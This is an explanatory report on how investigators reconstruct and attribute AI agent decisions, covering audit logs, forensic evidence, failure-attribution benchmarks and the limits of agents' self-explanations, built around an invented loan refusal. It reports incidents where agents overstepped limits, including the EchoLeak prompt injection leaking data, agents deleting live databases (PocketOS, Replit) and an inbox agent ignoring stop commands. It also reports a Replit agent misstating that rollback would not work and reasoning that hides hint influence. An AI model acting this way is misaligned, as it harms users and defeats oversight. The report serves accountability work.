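
Companies that keep the content have several ways to limit who sees it and for how long.

| Method | What reviewers can recover | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption | Everything, while someone has the key | Losing the key destroys the record, and a stolen key exposes it |
| Separate custody | Everything, if the custodian cooperates | Someone has to pay for and protect a second system |
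| Redaction | Everything except the removed passages | The removed passage may be the one in dispute |
| Timed deletion | Everything until the deadline, then hashes and outcomes at most | Nobody can replay the decision after the deadline |

Redaction is the riskiest of these for a loan decision. The lender cannot remove the income figure, because the refusal may have depended on it. Reviewers may also need the applicant's name, so that they can rerun the case under a different one if the applicant alleges discrimination. Encrypting the full context and giving the key to a small team outside the engineering department would preserve both details. The lender could still use redacted copies for routine maintenance.

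Removing an entry breaks the chain. But a lender may have to delete content on request as well as on schedule, because EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. *aiAuthZ* avoids the break by calculating each link from a hash of the content and the decision, rather than from the encrypted content. After the retention period, the program clears the encrypted content, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the deletion. An auditor can still verify the chain and see what the agent decided.

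Sharif's format replaces the deleted entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's number, time and place in the chain. The tombstone's text differs from the original, so the next link no longer matches. The tombstone therefore carries the original entry's hash, and the checking software accepts the mismatch. Someone could exploit this exception to hide an entry by replacing it with a tombstone that cites a privacy request. Reviewers would see that an entry had been removed, and should then ask to see the request. The *aiAuthZ* method seems preferable because it needs no such exception.

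The lender also has to decide when to delete the record. Sharif recommends keeping the trail of a high-risk system for at least 12 months, to leave time for audits and investigations. An applicant may learn of a problem later than that, for example when another bank explains that the bureau's income figure was wrong. Legal minimums aside, the deletion date should fall after the last date an applicant can complain, and a complaint should suspend deletion at every company that holds part of the record.

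### Records divided between companies

In the invented case, the lender has the application, the retrieved policy and the letter. The model provider has the details of the upgrade and perhaps its own log of the request. The data bureau knows where the income figure came from. If another firm supplied the checking component, that firm may have the only record of what the component compared. Nian and colleagues regard such scattered records as normal for agents, and add that people copy agents' output into emails and ticketing systems, which removes the information about its origin.

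Technical proposals concentrate on linking such records. In an architecture from Ericsson and Fraunhofer SIT, which the IETF published as a draft in September 2026, each party generates its own audit records and passes on shared information that connects them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a neutral organisation could run a ledger for the whole supply chain, in addition to the signed references a provider might publish. These methods can show that two records belong to the same decision, but they do not oblige a company to hand over its records.

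For that the lender needs contracts, and it has to agree them before a dispute begins. In the invented case, useful terms would require each supplier to:

- report the exact version of the model or tool that handled each request, and give notice of upgrades;
- keep its records for as long as the lender's applicants can complain, and stop deleting them when the lender reports a dispute;
- deliver the records within a fixed number of days, in a format that other software can read, with the public keys needed to check any signatures;
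- allow the lender to pass the records to a review board, a regulator or the applicant, under confidentiality if necessary;
- continue to meet these duties after the contract ends.

The fourth term matters because the applicant and the review board are not parties to the contract and may have no right to request anything from the provider themselves. A small lender may be unable to get such terms from a large model provider. It can still preserve the content of each exchange by logging every request it sends and every response it receives, but it would have no record of what changed in the upgrade.

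### Recovering authorship when logs are missing

In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested implicit execution tracing, a way to work out which agent wrote each part of a text when no other record survives. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing from the high scorers. The method slightly raises some scores and lowers others, in a pattern set by the agent's secret key. The resulting text reads normally but contains a statistical trace of the key.

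An auditor who has all the keys can later measure how well each stretch of about 64 tokens fits each agent's pattern. The auditor marks a boundary wherever the best fit changes from one agent to another, and assigns each segment to an agent. In tests with four to six agents in three arrangements, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Simpler watermarks, which also hide a pattern in the text, reached 74.4% to 84.2% on the same task. The hidden pattern had no significant effect on the agents' accuracy at arithmetic and school math problems.

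Finding the agent responsible for a failure is harder. In a separate test on records of failed tasks, the researchers removed the agents' names, used the hidden patterns to restore them, and asked a language model which agent was at fault. The model named the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on how they posed the question, compared with at most 4.2% without the patterns and 33% to 54% with the original names intact. The patterns therefore recovered a good part of the accuracy lost by removing the names, but an investigator who relied on the result would still blame the wrong agent in more than three-quarters of cases.

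The method works only if someone installed the keys before the agents ran, and it assumes the agents cooperate. Rewriting the text weakens the trace. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five percentage points, and the tests did not cover deliberate attempts to remove or forge the pattern. The invented lender would also need its model provider to build the keys into how the model chooses words. Even then, the refusal letter could show only which component drafted it, and the lender would still need a log to establish which policy the agent retrieved and who approved the letter.

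## Reconstructing what the agent did

When a complaint arrives, an investigator has to reconstruct the run from stored records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls this single-incident causal analysis and describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. A sensible order is to copy the evidence, establish how the agent was configured at the time, recover the information it had, rebuild the sequence of messages and tool calls, and then check each call against the system it acted on.

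### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and wrapper code. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular run. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures by the agent to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly, though the term does not assume that an agent thinks like a person. To identify the causes, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and details of the tools.

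Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From the public advisories, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning text. They did not have those records, so their framework still needs to be tested on a complete set.

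### The OpenClaw study

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what data OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, leaves on the computer that runs it. They first read the source code to find where the program might store data. They then installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and carried out one action at a time, such as sending a message, adding a calendar event or starting a sub-agent.

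After each action, Gruber and Hilgert saved a disk image, a complete copy of the machine's storage. Software compared each image with the one before it and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, content or timestamp. They filtered out unrelated background activity, opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had entered.

The testers knew what they had done, so they could link each file to an action. An investigator who finds the same kind of file on another computer has to infer the action from the file, which is less certain. In the tests, a request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file of periodic tasks, so someone who checked only the list of scheduled jobs could miss the reminder.

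Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five "planes":

| Plane | Question | Examples in OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the model arrive at the action? | Reasoning text, changes of model |
| Identity and configuration | What was the agent, and what could it do? | Settings, instruction files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What information had it accumulated? | Memory files, user profile, search index |
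| Communication | Who exchanged what with it? | Messages, uploaded files, channel settings |
| Actions and effects | What did it do? | Tool calls and results, histories of scheduled jobs |

One file can belong to several planes. The session transcript, OpenClaw's version of a trace, contains reasoning, messages and tool calls.

Gruber and Hilgert tested whether the planes fit other software by applying them to published studies of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for multi-agent systems, and the ChatGPT mobile app. Every AI-specific item in those studies fitted one of the planes. The reasoning and actions planes were empty for AutoGen, and a checklist would have exposed both gaps. They were empty partly because the earlier researchers had not looked for reasoning text and partly because AutoGen no longer kept runtime logs.

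The file locations apply to one fast-changing program, tested on one operating system, and the study did not cover working memory or network traffic. A lender's agent would store its records elsewhere, but an investigator could ask the same five questions about it.

### Preserving the evidence

Some of OpenClaw's records disappear quickly. The program deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when it starts, so an investigator who restarts the agent to see whether it still misbehaves could erase the logs of the incident. Entries in the list of sub-agent runs may last only an hour. Questioning the agent adds to the transcript and may lead it to rewrite its memory files. Investigators should therefore copy the disk before restarting or questioning the agent. Deleted conversations are easier to recover, since OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index.

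Model providers also delete records. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. If the loan applicant complained after six weeks, a copy kept for only 30 days would be gone unless someone had asked the provider to keep it longer.

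Investigators should also preserve records from the systems around the agent, such as databases and mail servers. *FALC* (2026), which catalogues the evidence AI systems produce, concludes that established forensic methods largely cover these systems and that most of the difficulty lies closest to the model. Part of the difficulty is access, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sets out a process for investigations with different degrees of access to the model. A lender that rents its model would normally have black-box access, which means it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model.

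### The configuration at the time

The agent's settings may have changed between the incident and the investigation. OpenClaw keeps backups of its main settings file, each with the time of its last change. If the backups date from 3 and 10 March and the incident happened on 7 March, the investigator should start from the 3 March version. The transcript records any switch to another model during a conversation, and runtime logs sometimes list the tools the model could call. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also keep a change log for every model version, covering its training data, learning methods and surrounding code.

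A settings file does not necessarily show everything an agent could do. In April 2026, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. A list of the agent's assigned tools might not have included that token, so investigators also need to establish which credentials the agent could access.

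### The information the agent had

The most important item missing from the OpenClaw study was the exact context, meaning the text OpenClaw assembles for the model. OpenClaw does not keep this text, so an investigator cannot be sure what the model received.

Two sources can serve as partial substitutes. OpenClaw's session index sometimes includes a report listing the files that went into the context, but the report may describe only the latest state. The transcript also contains the text of files that the agent read or edited, so an investigator can often rebuild earlier versions of them, but it does not show changes the user made to those files directly.

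Long conversations raise another problem because the wrapper may replace older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to an email inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces Yue's explanation that the inbox's size triggered compaction, which lost the instruction.

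An investigator with only the messages could show that Yue gave the instruction, but might wrongly conclude that the model ignored it while it was still in the context. Yue's explanation is plausible, but the investigator would need to check it against the summary that replaced the messages. It also does not account for the later commands to stop. OpenClaw can queue new messages while the agent is working, so the investigator should compare when Yue sent those commands with when they entered the context.

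### Messages, tool calls and their effects

OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier. The transcript records the call and its inputs, then the result under the same identifier. The result entry includes the output, the time and whether there was an error. Runtime logs also record the start and end of each call. If a call appears in those logs but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript.

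A transcript can mislead a reader in two ways. With some model providers, OpenClaw shows the user only the final text, so the user may never have seen a warning that appears in the transcript. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the instructions as coming from a "user", although software wrote them. The investigator has to trace such a conversation back to the agent that started it before attributing the request to a person.

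A tool's result is also only the reply the agent received. A mail program that reports success may have accepted the message without delivering it. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it.

The Replit incident of July 2025 shows why reconstructing an agent's actions matters. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the development platform Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted data from the live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

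Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that the agent had wrongly reported deleting the database. He may have meant only that the loss was not permanent, since he recovered the data. The database's log could show which records disappeared and when, but the published accounts include neither that log nor the full prompts.

Even a complete record of the agent's commands could be ambiguous. According to Replit's current documentation, the variable DATABASE_URL points to the development database during an agent's session and to the live database in a published app. At the time of the incident, a single database served both purposes. A command that is harmless today could therefore have been destructive then, and reviewers would need the configuration from that day to determine its effect.

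### The origin of each action

Once the sequence is complete, an investigator can ask what prompted each action. Gruber and Hilgert use four categories:

- *Directly instructed*: the user asked for this action, for example by telling the agent to delete a named file.
- *Interpreted from an ambiguous instruction*: the user asked for something like "tidy up my inbox", and the agent deleted old newsletters.
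- *Initiated by the agent*: no request called for the action.
- *Indeterminate*: the evidence does not support any of the other categories.

To choose between them, the investigator works backwards from the tool call through the reasoning text to a message, a memory entry or a scheduled job. If the investigator stops too early, a job that runs at 3 a.m. with no recent message may look like the agent's own initiative, even though the user set it up a month before. Gruber and Hilgert did not test whether different investigators would put the same action in the same category, and investigators seem likely to disagree about the boundary between interpretation and initiative.

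The categories also suit a personal assistant with one user better than a lender's agent. In the invented loan case, the applicant supplies information and the lender gives the instructions. If the system prompt told the agent to apply "the lending policy" without specifying a version, the agent was interpreting an ambiguous instruction when it used the old one. If the prompt named the current version, the agent departed from its instructions, and none of the four categories describes that well.

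### What the agent's own account is worth

Asking an agent what happened is the easiest way to investigate it, but its answers can be wrong. When Lemkin asked, the agent replied that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty, had run commands without permission and had made "a catastrophic failure". It also wrongly told Lemkin that rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. The trade publication The Stack found the feature in Replit's quick-start guide, which explained that it also reversed database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent made the mistake because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

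The admission is no more reliable than the false claim about rollback. The model generated both in reply to a question, from whatever was in its context at the time. The database log could confirm that the queries had returned nothing, but the published accounts contain no evidence that "panicked" describes what happened inside the model.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt a model's explanation of its own decision. Models lack access to the internal processes that produce their outputs, asking for an explanation can change the decision, and a model may give a coherent but misleading reason through error, bias or a tendency to agree with the user. An admission of fault to an angry customer is particularly weak evidence because the model may only be agreeing with the complaint. A later explanation may also come from a different version of the model, or from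 one whose context no longer includes the original documents.

Reasoning text that a model writes before acting is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards, because it is part of the sequence of events and a later complaint can't have influenced it. But the investigator may not have the whole text. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic returned the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings. Gruber and Hilgert, however, found the summaries from one Google model informative.

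Even the full text of a model's reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 40% of cases for the worst model and 90% for the best. In earlier tests, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

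A separate keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, although an answer might omit the hint because it is short. In either case, an investigator who has only the final answer would miss many of the acknowledgements. The exact rates are uncertain because Young found that different ways of classifying the same cases changed the result by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions with planted hints also differ from an agent's ordinary work.

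Some evidence suggests that a model's explanations help predict its decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make decisions, including predictions of heart disease and income, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw the explanation, and a model's own explanation helped more than one from another model. However, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong.

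Mayne and colleagues collected each explanation together with the decision, so their results provide little evidence about explanations requested weeks later. Results also vary by task. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models on deciding whether two records describe the same thing, and found their explanations fluent but only weakly related to what drove the decision. Methods that tested the model from outside were more reliable but required far more resources.

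An agent's explanation is therefore useful as a lead. If the lender's agent attributes the refusal to low income, the investigator can check the income figure and later test whether a higher one would have changed the result. Where possible, the finding should be based on records that the model did not write. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, describes a demonstration in which an agent could refund up to $25. When it requested $40, a control outside the model stopped the payment, and the control's record showed this regardless of what explanation the model gave.

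Investigators may also have less reasoning text to work with in future. The UK's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts and reviewed research on overseeing AI systems. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that models may come to reason in internal states that people cannot read, although the experts disagreed about whether such designs would become dominant.

### A timeline for the loan refusal

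In the invented loan case, suppose the refusal happened on 14 May. The lender kept the documents and the draft letter, but its log lists only the items in the model's context, not the assembled text. The data bureau, the policy library and the mail system have their own logs. An investigator could produce the following timeline, in which "recorded" means an entry made at the time documents the event, and "inferred" means the investigator concluded it from other evidence.

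| Time | Event or question | Status | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 May | The provider upgrades the model | Inferred | The version named in the model's responses changes |
| 5 May | What did the upgrade change? | Unknown | Only the provider has the details |
| 13 May, 16:40 | An employee revises the system prompt | Recorded | Deployment log, with both texts |
| 14 May, 10:02 | The agent reads the application | Recorded | Agent's log |
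| 10:02 | The agent receives an income figure of €31,000 | Recorded | Agent's log and bureau's log |
| 10:02 | Is the figure correct? | Unknown | The file contains no other proof of income |
| 10:03 | The agent retrieves version 6 of the policy, although version 7 is current | Recorded | Agent's log and policy library |
| 10:04 | The model receives the new prompt, the application, the income figure and version 6 | Inferred | List of items in the log |
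| 10:04 | The model drafts a refusal | Recorded | Stored draft |
| 10:04 | What led the model to refuse? | Unknown | The draft cites low income, but this does not establish the cause |
| 10:05 | The checking component passes the draft | Recorded | Entry reading "current policy confirmed" |
| 10:05 | The component does not look up the current version | Inferred | The policy library has no request from it |
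| 10:31 | Someone approves the letter | Recorded | Approval entry |
| 10:31 | Who approved it? | Unknown | The entry has no name |
| 10:31 | The approver sees only the letter | Inferred | Design of the approval screen |
| 10:32 | The letter goes out | Recorded | Agent's log and mail system |
| 10:32 | The agent closes the file | Recorded | Agent's log and file status |

The investigator should note what would overturn each inference. For example, the checking component could have made a comparison without contacting the library if it had its own list of policy versions. If login records showed that only two employees had the approval screen open at 10:31, the approver would still be unknown unless one of them confirmed approving the letter.

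## Finding the step and component where a decision went wrong

The timeline of the hypothetical loan refusal contains several possible faults, from the income figure at step 2 to the approval at step 6. Engineers call tracing a failure to a step and a component *failure attribution*. Most researchers who study it look for a single decisive step, but they define that step differently and can therefore identify different components as the source of the same failure.

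### Definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that most later work uses. Let τ be the trace of a run and Z(τ) its outcome, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were and let the later ones adjust. If the new run, τ(t), succeeds, step t contained a decisive error. Several steps may pass this test, so the definition takes the earliest:

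t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

The responsible component is the one that acted at t*. Zhang, Yin and colleagues applied the definition to 184 failures from 127 agent systems and published the results as a dataset called Who&When.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a second dataset, TraceElephant, around the point where failure becomes inevitable:

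t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

Under this definition, an early mistake is not decisive if a later component is meant to catch it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. They attribute the failure to the verifier.

Both definitions assume that the outcome was wrong. Suppose the loan applicant's income of €31,000 would have qualified under version 7 of the lending policy but not under version 6. Retrieving version 7 at step 3 would have led to an approval, so step 3 passes the Who&When test. Step 5 also passes, because a working check would have sent the agent back for the current policy. Who&When takes the earlier step, so the decisive step is step 3 and the responsible component is the retriever. Under the TraceElephant definition, the decisive step is step 5, because the lender could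 still have recovered until the checking component failed.

Read literally, the TraceElephant formula would not stop at step 5 either, since the approver could still have held the letter back. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering each component's role, and confirming the policy version was not the approver's job. If the lender had included that task in the approver's job description, step 6 would become the decisive step, even if the approver still saw only the letter. A company can therefore shift blame to people by formally assigning them checks they have no means of carrying out.

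If one firm supplied the retriever and another the checking component, the choice of definition also largely determines which firm the lender will complain to, though it does not settle who is legally responsible.

The decisive step also depends on what reviewers count as the failure. If the data bureau's income figure was too low, and the true income would have qualified the applicant under either policy, the earliest decisive step is step 2. If both policies would have refused the applicant based on the true income, the refusal has no decisive step under the Who&When definition, although the lender used an outdated policy.

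*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that if one component gives a faulty instruction and another carries it out faithfully, the instruction is the decisive step. The recipient's step is decisive only if it departs from the instruction or introduces a new error. For example, if a planning component had told the lender's retriever to fetch version 6, the fault would lie with the planner.

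In one of their cases, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. Later steps checked the plan and corrected a different part of the budget, but the hotel price stayed wrong. The annotators chose the step that first recorded the price. Under the TraceElephant definition, they might have chosen one of the later checks.

### How far experts agree

Even people who work from the same definition often choose different steps. Before any discussion, Chen and colleagues' three annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For LongRCA Bench, where runs average 156 steps, two annotators named the same component in 66.1% of comparisons and exactly the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of comparisons, their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

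Some disagreements are about where one component's responsibility ends and another's begins. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed search for a place within a five-minute walk. It was unclear whether the coordinating agent had failed to pass on this condition or the browsing agent had ignored it.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that each failure has one decisive step. They asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, an analyst faults the system for not searching the web first, while another considers it acceptable to start by writing code.

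In and colleagues conclude that automated tools look worse than they are because most tests accept only one answer. This is partly convincing. A tool that names the checking component in the loan case is not obviously wrong just because an annotator preferred the retriever. But their test measures how closely a model's ranking of steps matches the experts' ranking, and experts can agree on a step without establishing that it caused the failure.

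### How automated tools search a trace

Annotating the 184 Who&When failures took three experts about 84 hours, which is why researchers want to automate the work. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of asking a language model to find the decisive step:

- *All at once*: the model reads the entire trace and names a step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake. In the loan case, an unfounded doubt about the income figure would end the search at step 2.
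- *Binary search*: the model chooses the half of the trace that contains the mistake, then half of that, and so on. Seven steps need at most three choices, but one wrong choice rules out the right step for good.

Chen and colleagues tested these and two more:

- *Exploration*: an agent can list what every step produced, open the full input and output of any step, and submit an answer when ready.
- *Re-execution*: the exploring agent proposes up to three candidate steps and predicts what each should have produced. A program replays the run as far as the candidate, changes its input to steer the agent away from the error, and examines the next three steps.

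The tests covered 220 failures from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under a coordinator, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that writes code. The table shows average results across the three systems. In the last column, the tool did not have the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Right component | Right step | Right step, answer unknown |
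| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Exploration | 65.9% | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Re-execution | 66.7% | 33.3% | 27.6% |

The last column is closest to a loan dispute, because the parties disagree about whether the refusal was correct. GPT-4o produced all these results, and much stronger models now exist, so the differences between methods are more informative than the percentages.

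The exploring agent was much less accurate with incomplete records. When Chen and colleagues removed each step's input and the description of the system (its prompts, tools and design), its accuracy fell from about 30% to 17% for steps and from 66% to 54% for components. They also estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset from its logs, which contain only the agents' outputs. A similar log at the lender would contain the refusal letter but might not show that version 6 was in the model's context when it wrote the letter.

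Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The tool found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later, whereas a late error often leaves an obvious inconsistency nearby.

Re-execution improved step accuracy by only three percentage points. It also stops after three further steps, so it can show that the agent's behaviour improved but not that the run would have succeeded. The other methods ask a model to judge what would have happened if a step had been different, without rerunning anything.

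In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such judgements cannot separate the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the run at the step in question, change one thing and continue, and to measure how faithfully the restored run matches the original. In their test, they restored 24 saved states with nothing changed. At one tool failure rate, 9 of them behaved differently from the original run, and at another, 20 did. The saved states had left out the program's position in a sequence of random numbers, and all 24 matched once they restored it.

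### Accuracy of newer models

In 2025, GPT-4o at best found the right step in about 26% of Who&When's short traces and 9% of its long ones. Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8% of short traces and 35.7% of long ones.

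Those percentages fit 32 of 63 short traces and 10 of 28 long ones, which together make up only part of the dataset. With only 28 long traces, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 54%. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% on the long traces, just one trace more than Opus 5.

A larger test the following month gave similar figures. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all 126 short and 58 long traces. Their method works backwards from the final result, following handovers between agents and distinctive details that recur, such as numbers and identifiers. In the loan case, it might follow "€31,000" from the letter back to step 2. The model then reads those steps closely and the rest in outline. The method found the right step in 52.4% of short traces and 32.8% of long ones, while a competing method did better on the long ones, at 36.2%.

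Finding the decisive step is still much harder in longer runs. On the 1,140 failures in LongRCA Bench, Luo and colleagues found at most 23.6% of the decisive steps, using cheaper models than Sonnet 5.5. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reached 24.1% with their own method, which also named the right component in 51.1% of cases. That component score is less impressive than it looks, because always naming the component most often at fault in each group of tasks would have scored 40.3% without reading any traces.

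The search method can matter as much as the model. Even with GPT-4o, an older model, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the faulty step in 50.0% of short traces and 32.8% of long ones. It maps how information passes between steps, selects up to four candidate steps, and asks the model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

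Published scores are not always easy to reproduce. Liao and colleagues list Wang and colleagues' method at 45.6% on short traces and 29.3% on long ones, but it scored 36.5% and 13.8% when Luo and colleagues ran it with a DeepSeek model. The change of model may explain some of the drop, but Chen and colleagues also tried to reproduce four other published methods and could not match the reported results.

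### High scores for the wrong reason

Researchers can avoid arguments about the decisive step by creating failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a dataset, Who&When Pro, built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases in which the outcome changed to failure. The decisive step in each case is known because it is where the error was inserted.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that the inserted errors leave clues unrelated to the mistake. In one of the systems, which plays text-based games, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the faulty step in 310 of 311 traces. Choosing the last step with reasoning would therefore identify the faulty step in 99.7% of those traces, without any need to read their content.

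Xu and Gao trained two small models on these traces, and both scored at least 99.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without that training. When they added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of untrained models fell by at most 9. The trained models had evidently learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. A lender considering a tool with a very high score should therefore ask whether the test used naturally occurring failures, and whether any came from systems like the lender's own.

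### Probing and grafting

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses them to predict something about the text. Zheng and colleagues gave Who&When traces to seven small open models and recorded the activations at the end of each step. They trained probes to distinguish the decisive step from the others, then tested the probes on new traces.

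The probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. When asked directly, Qwen 7B, the largest of the seven, found the right step in at most 14.3% of short traces and 7.1% of long ones. A probe of the same model found it in 47.6% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the decisive step that they don't use in their answers.

Another possible explanation is that the probes may partly have learned what decisive steps in Who&When tend to look like, because they were trained on labelled failures from that dataset and the models answering directly were not. Xu and Gao tested a similar probe on a different dataset, where it found 77.8% of inserted errors but only 30.9% of natural ones, compared with 54.5% of natural ones for GPT-4.1. The failures in Who&When are natural, so inserted errors cannot explain the result there, but a probe might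 still do badly on a lender's traces.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers with a method they call grafting. It uses attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on. They used labelled examples to identify one group of heads that concentrate on the decisive step and another that strongly influence the answer. When the model reads a new trace, the first group is used to select a step by vote, and a program adjusts the second group to favour that step. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on short traces and from 7.1% to 10.7% on long ones.

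Both techniques require access to the model's internals, so the lender would have to run an open model on its own computers. They also examine the model that reads the trace afterwards, which may be a different model from the one that drafted the refusal. A probe that picks out step 3 is therefore not evidence of what happened inside the lender's model on 14 May.

### Using a tool's answer in a dispute

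The best tools are wrong about half the time on short traces and more often on long ones, so an automated attribution can suggest where to look but cannot serve as a finding against a component, its supplier or an employee. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide to testing and running such systems, recommends storing the tool's proposed attribution separately from the one a person signs. It allows a tentative automated label to stand only for minor, transient failures, and advises ruling out faults in the test and the surrounding systems before assigning any to the agent. At the lender, reviewers would first check whether the policy library had labelled version 6 as current.

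Asking several models helps produce a fuller list of candidates. A study by In and colleagues found that combining models from different companies matched the experts' rankings better than any single model did. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same clue may mislead them all. A shortlist is also more useful than a range of steps. Some researchers count an answer as correct if it falls within five steps of the right one, which narrows the search in a run of 150 steps but covers most or all of a run of seven.

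For the loan refusal, a tool might propose steps 2, 3 and 5 as candidates for the decisive step. The investigator should record how that step was defined, the model and version used, the records the tool received, and the tool's reason for proposing each candidate. The timeline supports steps 3 and 5, but step 2 needs evidence from outside the trace, such as the applicant's payslips.

These tools may be more reliable across many cases than in a single case. All three of the original methods made many errors on individual failures in the long Who&When traces, but each correctly identified the agent most often at fault. If the lender ran a tool on several hundred disputed refusals and it attributed most of them to the retriever, engineers would have good reason to inspect the retriever, but each applicant's case would still need its own investigation.

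## Testing whether the model, the prompt or a document made the difference

Failure attribution may point investigators to the retriever or the checking component, but it does not show whether a different model, system prompt or policy document would have changed the refusal. To test this, investigators can first search the context for the passages most likely to have influenced the decision, then rerun the decision many times with one suspected cause changed. A context can contain hundreds of passages and each test takes many runs, so searching first keeps the number of reruns manageable.

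### Finding candidate causes in the context

Context attribution scores each part of the context by how much it contributed to the model's response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it. If the model refused a loan because it misread a clause in the lending policy, that clause caused the refusal but doesn't support it. A model's own citations are usually corroborative, so they may omit the passage that caused its response.

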